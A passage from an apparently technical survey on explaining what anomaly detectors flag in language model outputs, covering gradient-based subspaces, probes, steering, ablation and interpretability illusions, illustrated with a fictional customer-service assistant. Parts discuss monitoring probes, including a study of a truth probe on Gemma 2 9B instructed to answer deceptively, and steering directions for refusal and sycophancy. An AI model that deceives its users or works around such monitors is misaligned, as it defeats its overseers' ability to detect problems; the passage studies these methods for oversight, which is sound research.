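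Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested whether such gradients predict the effect of real changes in wording. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, they added up the slopes along the straight line between two versions and compared the total with the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary distance between the embeddings.

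Let h be the activations at one layer and one token of a prompt. The remaining layers turn h into a score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Active subspace analysis needs a function that returns a single number, so we choose one, such as the difference between two tokens' scores. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The *model's subspace* is the active subspace of the chosen function, with h as its input.

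### The choice of output

Suppose the polite assistant is choosing the first word of a reply from only three options, "Thank", "Sorry" and "Your" (as in "Your parcel is on its way"). Let h₁ measure how annoyed the customer is and h₂ how much the company is at fault, and let the scores of the three words be 2h₁, 2h₁ + h₂ and 0, respectively.

| Chosen output | Gradient | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
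| Score of "Thank" minus score of "Your" | (2, 0) | Annoyance |
| Score of "Thank" minus score of "Sorry" | (0, −1) | Fault |
| Log probability of "Thank" at h = (0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33) | Annoyance |
| Log probability of "Thank" at h = (3, 0) | (0.002, −0.50) | Fault |

Two reasonable ways to measure what makes the assistant say "Thank" give directions at right angles. The log probability of "Thank" can give either direction, depending on the prompt. When the customer is clearly annoyed, "Your" is already very unlikely, so the probability of "Thank" depends almost entirely on how "Thank" compares with "Sorry".

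We should compare a flagged cluster with the replies the model would otherwise have written. So to choose two tokens, we must already know what the flagged replies share, which is what the analysis is meant to find.

A poor choice of output can also be harder to notice. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took gradients of the score difference between two answer letters in multiple-choice questions about social norms. They scaled each prompt's gradient to length 1 and kept the smallest number of leading directions (2, 4, 8 or 16) that captured at least 90 per cent of the squared length of gradients from other prompts. These directions affect which letter the model picks, but the letter may not reflect the model's judgement. When the researchers reassigned the letters, a steering direction meant to favour one judgement mostly kept favouring the letter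 previously assigned to it.

### Covering every next token

We can avoid choosing two tokens by averaging over all of them. For each possible next token y, take the gradient of log p(y|h), where p(y|h) is the token's probability, and weight it by that same probability:

G = E[∇log p(y|h) ∇log p(y|h)ᵀ].

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls G the pullback Fisher matrix. For a small step v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the step is about ½vᵀGv. In the three-word example at h = (0, 0), the eigenvalues of G are 0.96 and 0.15, and the leading direction is 17 degrees from the annoyance direction.

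The approximation is accurate for small steps. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in 99 cases across 11 models. The ratio between them had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

At a given prompt, G usually has few large eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions in GPT-2 Small was between 2 and 17 per cent of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than about eight directions. However, for these larger models they had to approximate G using only 50 directions, so the figure could not have exceeded 1.2 per cent.

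The eigenvectors of G, like those of any gradient matrix, depend on units. Picozzi points out that we can apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer without changing the model's behaviour. This would generally change the eigenvectors of G, so the model's behaviour alone doesn't determine the leading directions.

### How far a layer can be reduced

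Active subspaces have been computed for hidden layers since at least 2019, when Cui, Zhang and colleagues used them in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* to make image classifiers smaller. They chose the network's loss on the correct label as the output. They computed its gradient matrix over the activations of VGG-19, a network trained to sort small pictures into ten classes, and counted the directions needed to reach 95 per cent of the eigenvalue total. Layer 4, with 8,192 neurons, needed 105 directions. Layers 5, 6 and 7, with 16,384 neurons each, needed 84, 54 and 36.

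The researchers then cut the network after layer 7, kept that layer's output along 50 directions, and replaced all the later layers with a quadratic function of those 50 numbers. Accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points from its original 93.28 per cent, and retraining recovered the loss. When they cut after layer 5 instead, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and retraining reduced that loss to 1.8 points.

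The method worked less well on ResNet-110, which lost more than 3 points even after retraining. ResNet adds each layer's input to its output, so the derivative of one layer with respect to the previous one is the identity matrix plus a correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that this keeps many directions active. Language models also add each layer's input to its output, but the results of Wang and colleagues show that the models' sensitivity can still be highly concentrated.

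Cui and colleagues also used leading eigenvectors to attack the networks. Starting from the original pictures, they repeatedly stepped along the current leading direction to build one small change to add to every picture. This changed VGG-19's label for about 75 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 17 per cent for a random change of the same size. A network can be very sensitive to a direction that means nothing to people. After a similar attack, for example, another network labelled a picture of trousers as a t-shirt or top, though a person would still see trousers.

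In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) hoped to find directions that people could interpret. They first dropped directions along which a layer's activations hardly varied, and rescaled the rest to vary equally. They then computed a gradient matrix for every feature of the next layer they analysed, rather than for a single output, and added these matrices together. The eigenvectors of the sum became the new axes, and they dropped those with eigenvalues near zero. This removed directions that PCA would keep because they vary a lot, even though they have little or no effect on later layers.

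The method worked on small networks. In a model trained to add numbers modulo 113, the researchers counted about 14 apparently irrelevant directions in the middle layer with PCA and 3 with the new method, over five training runs. In an image classifier, the new method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. To check their interpretation, the researchers moved each picture's activations along this direction to the average for its true group, which raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent.

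In GPT-2 small, however, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, and the others were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. Knowing that later layers respond to a direction was not enough to tell what it represented.

### Averaging slopes without squaring them

A more recent method labels each direction from the start with a token from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) computes how each activation affects the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averages these derivatives over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction for every token, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the model more likely to produce that token.

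The method averages the derivatives themselves, not their squares, so effects with opposite signs in different contexts cancel, as they did for (x₁ + x₂)². Here the cancellation is deliberate because it removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word, whereas an active subspace would keep both.

Combinations of a few of these directions account for at most 10 per cent of the activation variance at any layer, but they strongly influence what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token, they replaced part of the representation of its item with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing only the part made of word directions put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when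 they replaced the remainder, scaled to the same size. Reading words off the activations without changing them is weaker evidence, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that such readings do not show that the model uses the information.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the same averaged derivatives to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into "live" directions, which strongly affect the final layer, and "quiet" ones. When they deleted the quiet directions and kept the other 1,536 of 2,304, the model retained 92 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer's activations provide over a layer of zeros, so the quiet directions still had some effect.

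Noroozi and colleagues warn that a direction that has little effect on average may matter in specific contexts. A rare anomaly could easily be one of those contexts, so to explain a flagged cluster, we should compute the model's subspace from the prompts that led to the flagged outputs, not only from ordinary text.

### Directions over the weights

Some researchers compute active subspaces over a network's parameters, mainly its weights, instead of its activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, so moving along a direction in this space changes the model itself. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (Flynn, Jantre and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. The method varies the weights along the few directions that most affect the output and measures how much the predictions differ among versions that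 fit the training data.

Memory limits the standard method, because storing 128 gradients for 500 million weights takes about 256 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Flynn and colleagues assign each weight at random to one of, say, 256 groups, give it a random sign, and let the weights in a group change only together, so each gradient has 256 components. They could then handle networks with 500 million weights, whereas the standard method ran out of memory above about 30 million. The two methods were about equally accurate on five small regression datasets. All the networks had only one hidden layer, so these results are not yet evidence about language models.

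A subspace of weights lies in a different space from the detector's subspace, so angles between them are undefined. The weight subspace could help show which changes in training might have produced an anomaly, but a subspace of activations is more useful for studying how the model produces a particular reply.

### Joining the detector to the model

Even a subspace of activations may lie in a different space from the detector's, because many detectors work on embeddings of finished replies. The two functions can still be joined. Let y be a complete reply and s(y) the detector's score for it. The model samples its replies, so the same activations h can lead to many of them, each with a probability p(y|h). The expected score is

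g(h) = Σ p(y|h) s(y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Changing h changes the probabilities, but not the score of any given reply, so the gradient is Σ s(y)∇p(y|h). Since ∇p = p∇log p, we can write this as

∇g(h) = E[s(y) ∇log p(y|h)].

To estimate the right-hand side without listing every reply, we sample some replies from the model, multiply the gradient of each reply's log probability by its score, and average the results. Researchers use the same identity to train language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward in place of the score. We don't need to differentiate the detector, so this works even if the detector is made of decision trees. We then average ∇g∇gᵀ over the flagged prompts to get a gradient matrix. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in the model's activations that most affect the detector's score.

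Neither function can provide this by itself. In the example of the polite assistant, the detector's gradient shows that shortening a reply raises its score, but not what leads the model to write short replies. The matrix G, computed for whole replies, shows which activations affect the text, but its leading direction might be the subject of the customer's message, which changes many words without changing the score. The gradient of g should point along annoyance, because more annoyance makes short, high-scoring replies more likely. This would be true even if the embeddings had no direction for annoyance.

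The composed function g also has the detector's faults. If some of the score comes from a chance bump, g will show how the model's activations lead to replies that fall on that bump.

### Noise and cost

Estimates of ∇g can be very noisy. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely replies that score 2 and 1, and the slopes of their log probabilities along some direction are 0.5 and −0.5. The true slope of g is 0.25, but each sample gives either 1 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.75. It would take 900 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true slope.

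We can reduce the noise by subtracting a suitable constant from every score. This leaves ∇g unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log p zero. If we subtract the mean score of 1.5, both replies give exactly 0.25, so one sample is enough. With real replies some noise remains, but subtracting the average score of the other replies to the same prompt should remove much of it.

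Sensitive directions are harder to find for long replies because the gradient of a reply's log probability is a sum of one term per token, and the variances of these terms add up. If every token contributed equally, a 200-token reply would have 200 times the variance of a single token, or about 14 times the standard deviation. If only the reply's opening affects the score, most of this variance is noise.

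Noise can also produce a false subspace. Suppose every reply had the same score c. The true gradient would be zero, but without the correction, an estimate from K replies would have covariance c²G/K. The estimated gradient matrix would therefore have the same eigenvectors as G, and we might mistake the model's most sensitive directions for ones that affect the detector.

To avoid this, we can split the replies to each prompt into two halves and estimate the gradient separately from each. Multiplying one estimate by the transpose of the other and averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the matrix, because the errors in the two halves are independent. We then average the result with its transpose to make it symmetric. It may have negative eigenvalues, which the true matrix cannot have, and their size roughly indicates how much noise remains.

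For 500 flagged prompts and 100 replies to each, we have to generate 50,000 replies and compute a gradient for each. For comparison, Wang and colleagues needed a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model per case to find a steering direction from an approximate G. The composed function is therefore practical for a company studying one important cluster, but probably not for every cluster a detector flags. It also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only for open models.

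### What slopes leave out

A gradient describes the effect of small changes around one point. A ten-token message to Qwen3-0.6B has 10,240 embedding coordinates, but all their influence on the next token passes through a final layer of 1,024 numbers. Very small steps in at least 9,216 independent directions therefore have no effect on the next token. Cavanagh and colleagues note that such a direction may still have an effect further along a path.

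This matters most when a mechanism is *saturated*, or so strongly active that a little more or less makes no difference. Suppose the assistant thanks the customer with probability p, whose logit u rises one for one with annoyance. The slope of p with respect to annoyance is p(1 − p), as with a detector's probability, so its square is about 60,000 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. If the flagged replies come from very annoyed customers, annoyance could almost vanish from the gradient matrix of g, even though removing the annoyance entirely would stop the thanks.

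Differentiating u instead of p would solve the problem in this example, but not if the saturation occurred earlier in the network, for instance in a neuron that has reached its maximum output. A more general remedy is to measure slopes at several points between the activations for a neutral version of the message and those for the original, as Cavanagh and colleagues did for pairs of prompts.

How much a direction contributes to the anomaly depends on both the slope of g along it and how far the activations moved, so a steep slope alone doesn't show that the direction explains the anomaly. Suppose g has a slope of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another. If the activations for flagged and ordinary prompts differ by 0.1 along the steep direction and by 3 along the shallow one, the steep direction accounts for a difference of about 0.2 in the score and the shallow one for about 1.5.

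Finally, the gradient doesn't show what produced the activation. The assistant might represent a customer as annoyed because the message is in capital letters, because the customer complained earlier in the conversation, or because the company instructed it to treat every customer as upset. All three could lead to the same activations at the layer we study, and so to the same gradient. To tell them apart, we would have to change the prompt or trace the activation back through earlier layers.

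## What fails when the detector's directions are not the model's own?

A detector's directions can differ from the model's in two ways. In the first, the detector works on embeddings from a separate text encoder, as SPARKER did with the lines of verse. Llama didn't use those embeddings when it wrote its share of the lines. We can't measure the angle between a direction in the encoder's space and one in the model's activation space, or steer the model by adding the detector's direction to its activations, because the vectors belong to different spaces. Only the text connects the two spaces, so the composed function of the previous section relies on sampled replies.

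One shortcut is to train a linear probe to predict each reply's position along the detector's direction from the activations that produced the reply. The probe's weights then give a direction in the model's own activation space. But if the probe works, we learn only that the activations contain this information, and the model may not use it.

This second mismatch can also occur when the detector works on activations from the start. The detector may rely on a *passive correlate*, something recorded in the activations that is unusual in the flagged cluster but has no effect on the behaviour we want to explain. The names in the modular-addition prompts were probably a passive correlate, since they hardly affected Mistral's answers.

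### A passive correlate in numbers

Suppose the polite assistant's activations have only two coordinates. As before, h₁ measures how annoyed the customer is, while h₂ records whether the message came through the company's complaint form. Among normal prompts, the two are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.04, respectively. The flagged prompts have the same spread around a mean of (0.5, 0.5), because annoyed customers use the form more often. We want to explain the score of "Thank" minus the score of "Your", which equals 3h₁, so the form has no effect on it.

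The detector's gradient lies along Σ⁻¹μ, which is

(0.5/1, 0.5/0.04) = (0.5, 12.5).

The detector relies almost entirely on the form because a shift of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations along h₂ but only half a standard deviation along h₁. The model's gradient is (3, 0), which is about 88 degrees from the detector's direction.

| Change to the activations | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| One unit along the detector's direction | 0.12 |
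| One unit along the model's direction | 3 |
| The cluster's actual shift, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |

The flagged prompts raise the output by 1.5 on average, which multiplies the odds of "Thank" over "Your" by about 4.5. Someone who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that the cluster has nothing to do with the thanks. The second row shows only how sensitive the model is to annoyance, not how annoyed these customers were.

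An explanation should therefore report the change in output that the cluster's actual shift produces. This is also the only one of the three quantities that doesn't depend on the units. Standardising the coordinates reduces the angle from 88 to 79 degrees and increases the effect of a unit step along the detector's direction from 0.12 to 0.59, but the effect of the shift is still 1.5.

Splitting the shift into its two parts shows where the detector and the model differ:

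| Part of the shift | Change in the detector's score | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance, (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Complaint form, (0, 0.5) | 6.25 | 0 |

The complaint form accounts for 96 per cent of the change in the detector's score and none of the change in the assistant's output. "These messages came through the complaint form" would explain why the detector flagged the cluster, but not why the assistant said thanks. The covariance correction, which turns a filter into a pattern, recovers the shift (0.5, 0.5). That shift does raise the output by 1.5, but half of it is still the form.

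In this example we know which coordinate the model uses, but with a real model we have to find out. The usual tests for this differ a good deal in what they can establish.

### Comparing the directions

The quickest test is to compute the principal angles between the detector's subspace and the model's. These angles depend on the units, and they need a baseline because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions 88 degrees apart would be a closer match than most random pairs.

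In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient matrix of a language model's next-token loss over its activations, and then the share of the matrix's eigenvalue total that falls inside a probe's subspace. They divide this share by k/d, the average for a random subspace with k of the d dimensions. In the example above, the detector's direction captures 0.16 per cent of the model's squared slope, while a random direction would capture 50 per cent on average.

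They also found that training a probe badly can make it appear better aligned with the model. When they trained probes for parts of speech on a quarter or less of the data, the peak of the measure (on a logarithmic scale) rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value. To correct for this, they train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its result. The difference stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value. The same problem could affect a detector of rare anomalies, which is likely to be a poorly trained probe. A direction from a null run could serve as the control.

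The researchers followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For several concepts, the alignment rose and then fell while probes still decoded the concept as well as before. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 of 143,000 and then diverged from them, but probes could still read word frequencies from its activations. The probe's ability to tell whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, before the model's own choice between correct and incorrect verbs, which improved fastest around step 1,400.

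Wang and colleagues warn against treating their measure as evidence that a model uses a concept. A small angle shows that the output is sensitive to what the detector reads, but it doesn't show that the flagged prompts moved the activations in that direction, or moved them far enough to matter. A large angle doesn't rule out an effect, as the example shows.

### Removing what the detector reads

We can test this more directly by removing the detector's direction from the activations and letting the model continue. For a direction u of length 1, we replace h with h − (u · h)u, where h is measured from the normal average. In the example, this moves the mean of the flagged prompts from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.48, −0.02). The average detector score falls to that of normal prompts, but the output falls only from 1.5 to 1.44, so we correctly conclude that the model barely uses the direction.

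It also shows how a repair could go wrong. If a company removed this direction to stop the thanks and then checked the result with the same detector, the detector would no longer find the cluster, but the assistant would still thank people almost as often as before.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on a probe for truth. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, and ranked the features once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by the size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

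Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive, though chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and measured how often the answer flipped and how much the probe's score moved relative to its usual size.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
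| Largest contributors to the probe's score, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features near the top of both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. We would expect this if many of the probe-aligned features were passive correlates.

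The fourth row gives a reason for caution about the model's gradients, because the features with the largest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that some of these features are close to zero on real prompts, so removing them changes almost nothing even if their gradients are large. The most effective set was chosen partly by how active each feature was.

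Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the probe had found something that affects the model. But the label "truth" is misleading. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features near the top of both rankings made the model more inclined to answer "False", not more honest. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The study covers one layer of one model on one task, so the percentages themselves may not carry over.

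The size of the removed set also matters. The flip rate rose to 31 per cent when the researchers removed 96 of the features that the two rankings shared, then dropped to 10 per cent when they removed 126, because the last features removed pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the largest set would have underestimated the effect by about two thirds.

If removing a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores it, because the effects of several features may cancel or another part of the network may compensate for the removal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, a 2026 paper on tracing the circuits behind probes, describes a stricter design with two removals. Removing the features that support only the probe's score should lower that score and leave the next token unchanged. Removing the features that support only the next token should change the token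 and leave the score unchanged. If both happen, a general weakness in the removal method can't explain the result.

### Steering along the detector's direction

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, while steering tests whether a push along it is enough to change the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods for finding directions work for detection and steering, using 500 concepts, two sizes of Gemma 2 and 144 training examples per concept. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

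| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

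The probe and the difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well. This is consistent with the distinction between patterns and filters. In the two-coordinate example, a unit step along the difference between averages changes the output by 2.1, compared with 0.12 along the detector's filter. Choosing an autoencoder feature for its detection accuracy greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later argued that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, but that claim doesn't affect the gap between the probe and the difference between averages.

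The gap between decoding a concept and controlling the model's output also varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for relations between broader and narrower concepts, two Llama models did fairly well on both. In Qwen3 14B, the relations could often be decoded with reasonable accuracy, but the directions only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

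A steering score can be low even when the model uses the direction. The researchers may have steered at the wrong layer, steered so strongly that the text became incoherent, or taken the activations from the wrong token. In the experiments described earlier, using the wrong token made most fears seem impossible to steer.

### What the steering changed

When steering does work, it may change something other than what we think. Gao and colleagues split each steering direction into the part inside the model's subspace, which they had computed for the choice of answer letter, and the part outside it. The inside part had only 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length, which puts the direction about 67 degrees from the subspace, but it kept 96.3 per cent of the measured effect. The outside part kept 1 per cent. Someone who looked only at the angle would have thought the direction was largely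 unrelated to the output.

After the researchers reassigned the answer letters, steering still tended to push the model towards the old letter. Averaged over five reassignments, the shift towards that letter was about twelve times as large as the shift towards the intended judgement. The shift towards the old letter almost disappeared when they built the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the question and the lettered options. So most of the measured success of steering depended on information about the answer format.

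This result has exceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B favoured meaning over letters when the researchers also varied the type of label and the order of the options. All four models together favoured meaning when judging actions as bad, ok or good. A published steering direction for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice letters but no clear effect on freely written replies, while one for sycophancy increased sycophancy only in freely written replies. To explain a flagged cluster of replies, we should therefore measure how steering affects complete replies.

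Gao and colleagues also used a good control. Besides completely random vectors, which are easy to beat, they took random combinations of real activations, projected them into the model's subspace and scaled them to the length of the inside part. These controls disturbed the answer probabilities almost as much overall, but moved them towards the expected letter only about a twenty-third as much. Lying inside the sensitive subspace was therefore not enough to produce the shift towards that letter.

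Directions from null runs would be another control for a detector. If steering along them produces thanks as often as steering along the real direction does, the result comes from the procedure, not the cluster.

### Removing unwanted topics from a direction

The difference between the two groups' averages is a better starting point for steering than a detector's filter, but it reflects everything that distinguishes the groups, including accidental differences in topic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, using a training set in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, and its steering score was 46 per cent lower than that of a direction from a balanced set.

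Their remedy needs several other groups of examples. For each group c, they compute a matrix S_c, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ, where m is the average of all the groups' means. They then take the leading eigenvectors of

S_target − r × (the average of S_c over the other groups),

where r sets how strongly the other groups count. These are directions along which the target group varies a lot and the others vary little. Projecting the target's displacement from m onto them gives the steering direction. On the skewed data, its cosine with the topic was only 0.071, and the score fell by 12 per cent. Across AxBench's concepts, the method scored between 75 and 151 per cent higher than the plain difference between averages, depending on the model.

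Like active subspace analysis, the method takes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix, but it builds the matrix from activations, without gradients of either the detector or the model. It can therefore remove a topic that other groups share, but not a passive correlate found only in the flagged cluster. If only the flagged prompts came through the complaint form, for example, traces of the form would remain in the activations after the projection.

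It also fails when the only groups are a reference set and a flagged cluster that differs from it by a pure shift. The two means are then equally far from m on opposite sides, so both groups have the same matrix S, and with r = 1 the difference is exactly zero. In the experiments, adding 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. A company could use clusters it had already explained as the other groups, though nobody seems to have tried this. Xenos and colleagues leave using their directions for monitoring to a separate evaluation.

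### When an intervention creates the effect

Even a clear effect from steering or removal can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that *activation patching* has the same problem. In this method, researchers run a model on one prompt but replace some of its activations with those from another. Even if this changes the answer to that of the other prompt, the model may not store the relevant information in the part that was replaced.

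Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve the third unit. But if we run the network on x = 1 and copy the position along this direction from a run with x = 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch exactly reproduces the output for x = 5, although the network never uses this direction. This happens because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to change the second, which is normally zero.

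Two other interventions are misleading in the same way. Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden units changes the output through the second unit. Removing the direction from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output drops to zero. All three tests would suggest that the network depends on a direction that plays no part in its normal operation.

A detector's filter is especially likely to cause this problem because it magnifies directions along which normal activations hardly vary, and a connected but silent unit is one such direction. If an activation has variance 0.0001, a chance difference of 0.01 between the two sets produces a weight of 100. Steering along the filter might then change the model's replies dramatically for reasons unrelated to the cluster.

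Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". They searched one layer for a direction that carried the order of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the right name's lead over the wrong one. After they took out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, patching removed only 13.5 per cent. Replacing the layer's entire activation increased the lead by 8 per cent. Patching along a direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, instead reversed the lead, even after a similar correction.

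Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and they show that the proposed check can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. If we keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), patching from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20 per cent of the intended change.

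This objection to the check is sound, though the example's result depends on whether the remaining parts are rescaled. Without rescaling, the same calculation keeps 40 per cent of the change for the misleading direction, so the check scores the wrong direction higher. If we rescale the remaining parts to length 1, both point along (0, 2, 1) and both give the full change. The check can't separate the two directions in a network with a single output, because only one hidden direction affects that output.

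Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial change in the scores still matters, because several components may each contribute part of a signal. The two groups disagree about what to call the phenomenon and how strong the evidence is in real language models. They agree that such directions will be common, and neither disputes the arithmetic of the small network.

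Interventions on a flagged cluster should stay close to the activations that real prompts produce. Makelov and colleagues' second check helps test this by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then comparing how much real activations vary along each. It exposes the problem in the small network, where the second unit never varies. The size of the step also matters. In the two-coordinate example, a unit step along the detector's direction is nearly five standard deviations, far beyond anything in the flagged prompts. A better step size is the average difference between each flagged prompt and a neutral rewrite of it.

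The strongest evidence would come from both subtracting that difference from the flagged runs and adding it to neutral runs. Subtracting it should make the thanks less common, adding it should make them more common, and matched controls should do neither. Even this would show only that the shift as a whole matters. To find out whether the annoyance or the complaint form is responsible, we can send the same annoyed message through both channels and compare the replies. This comparison needs no directions, but someone has to think of the form as a possible cause first, and the detector's direction would suggest it.

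### What a passive correlate is still good for

A direction that doesn't affect the model's output can still be the best way to find the anomalous outputs. With equal numbers of flagged and normal prompts, the detector in the two-coordinate example would classify 90 per cent correctly. A classifier that used only annoyance, the one thing that does affect the model's output, would get 60 per cent right. The detector's direction is therefore better than the model's for collecting examples to review or estimating how many replies are affected.

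The experiments support this defence. The truth probe had an AUROC of 0.98 even though removing the features most aligned with it changed few answers. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The detectors' ranking also changed little when only about 1 per cent of the examples contained the concept, although those detectors had been trained on correct labels.

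The correlation can end without warning. If the company closes the complaint form and annoyed customers write through the ordinary channel, the assistant still thanks them as often as before, because its output still rises by 1.5. But the flagged prompts now differ from normal ones only by (0.5, 0), which changes the detector's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the detector's accuracy falls from 90 to 52 per cent. If the company instead moves all its customers to the form, the detector will give high scores to prompts from people who aren't annoyed.

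## How is a direction put into words, and do other methods do it more directly?

In the last example, we knew that one coordinate measured annoyance and the other recorded the complaint form. A real direction in the Dante embedding space would be a list of 384 numbers, one for each coordinate, and these coordinates have no names, unlike the inputs in the Higgs study. Someone still has to find out what changes along the direction.

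### Reading the outputs at both ends

The simplest way to put a direction into words is to sort real outputs by their position along it and read the ones at each end. Reading only one end can mislead, because if the top outputs are all polite, the direction may represent politeness, or all the outputs may be polite wherever they fall. Rude outputs at the bottom would support the first explanation.

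Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that interpreting a direction from its highest-scoring examples can easily mislead. BERT's last layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers, and the researchers looked for the sentences that gave the highest values of one of them, neuron 221. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

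Other neurons behaved in the same way, averaging 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Two people also read the ten top sentences for each neuron and for random directions. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for sets of ten sentences picked at random. So finding something in common among the outputs at the end of a direction is almost no evidence that the direction is special.

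This happens because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The few sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic, which depends on the sentences available. Unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the others supplied 48 per cent of all top sentences, although the patterns remained when the researchers left these questions out.

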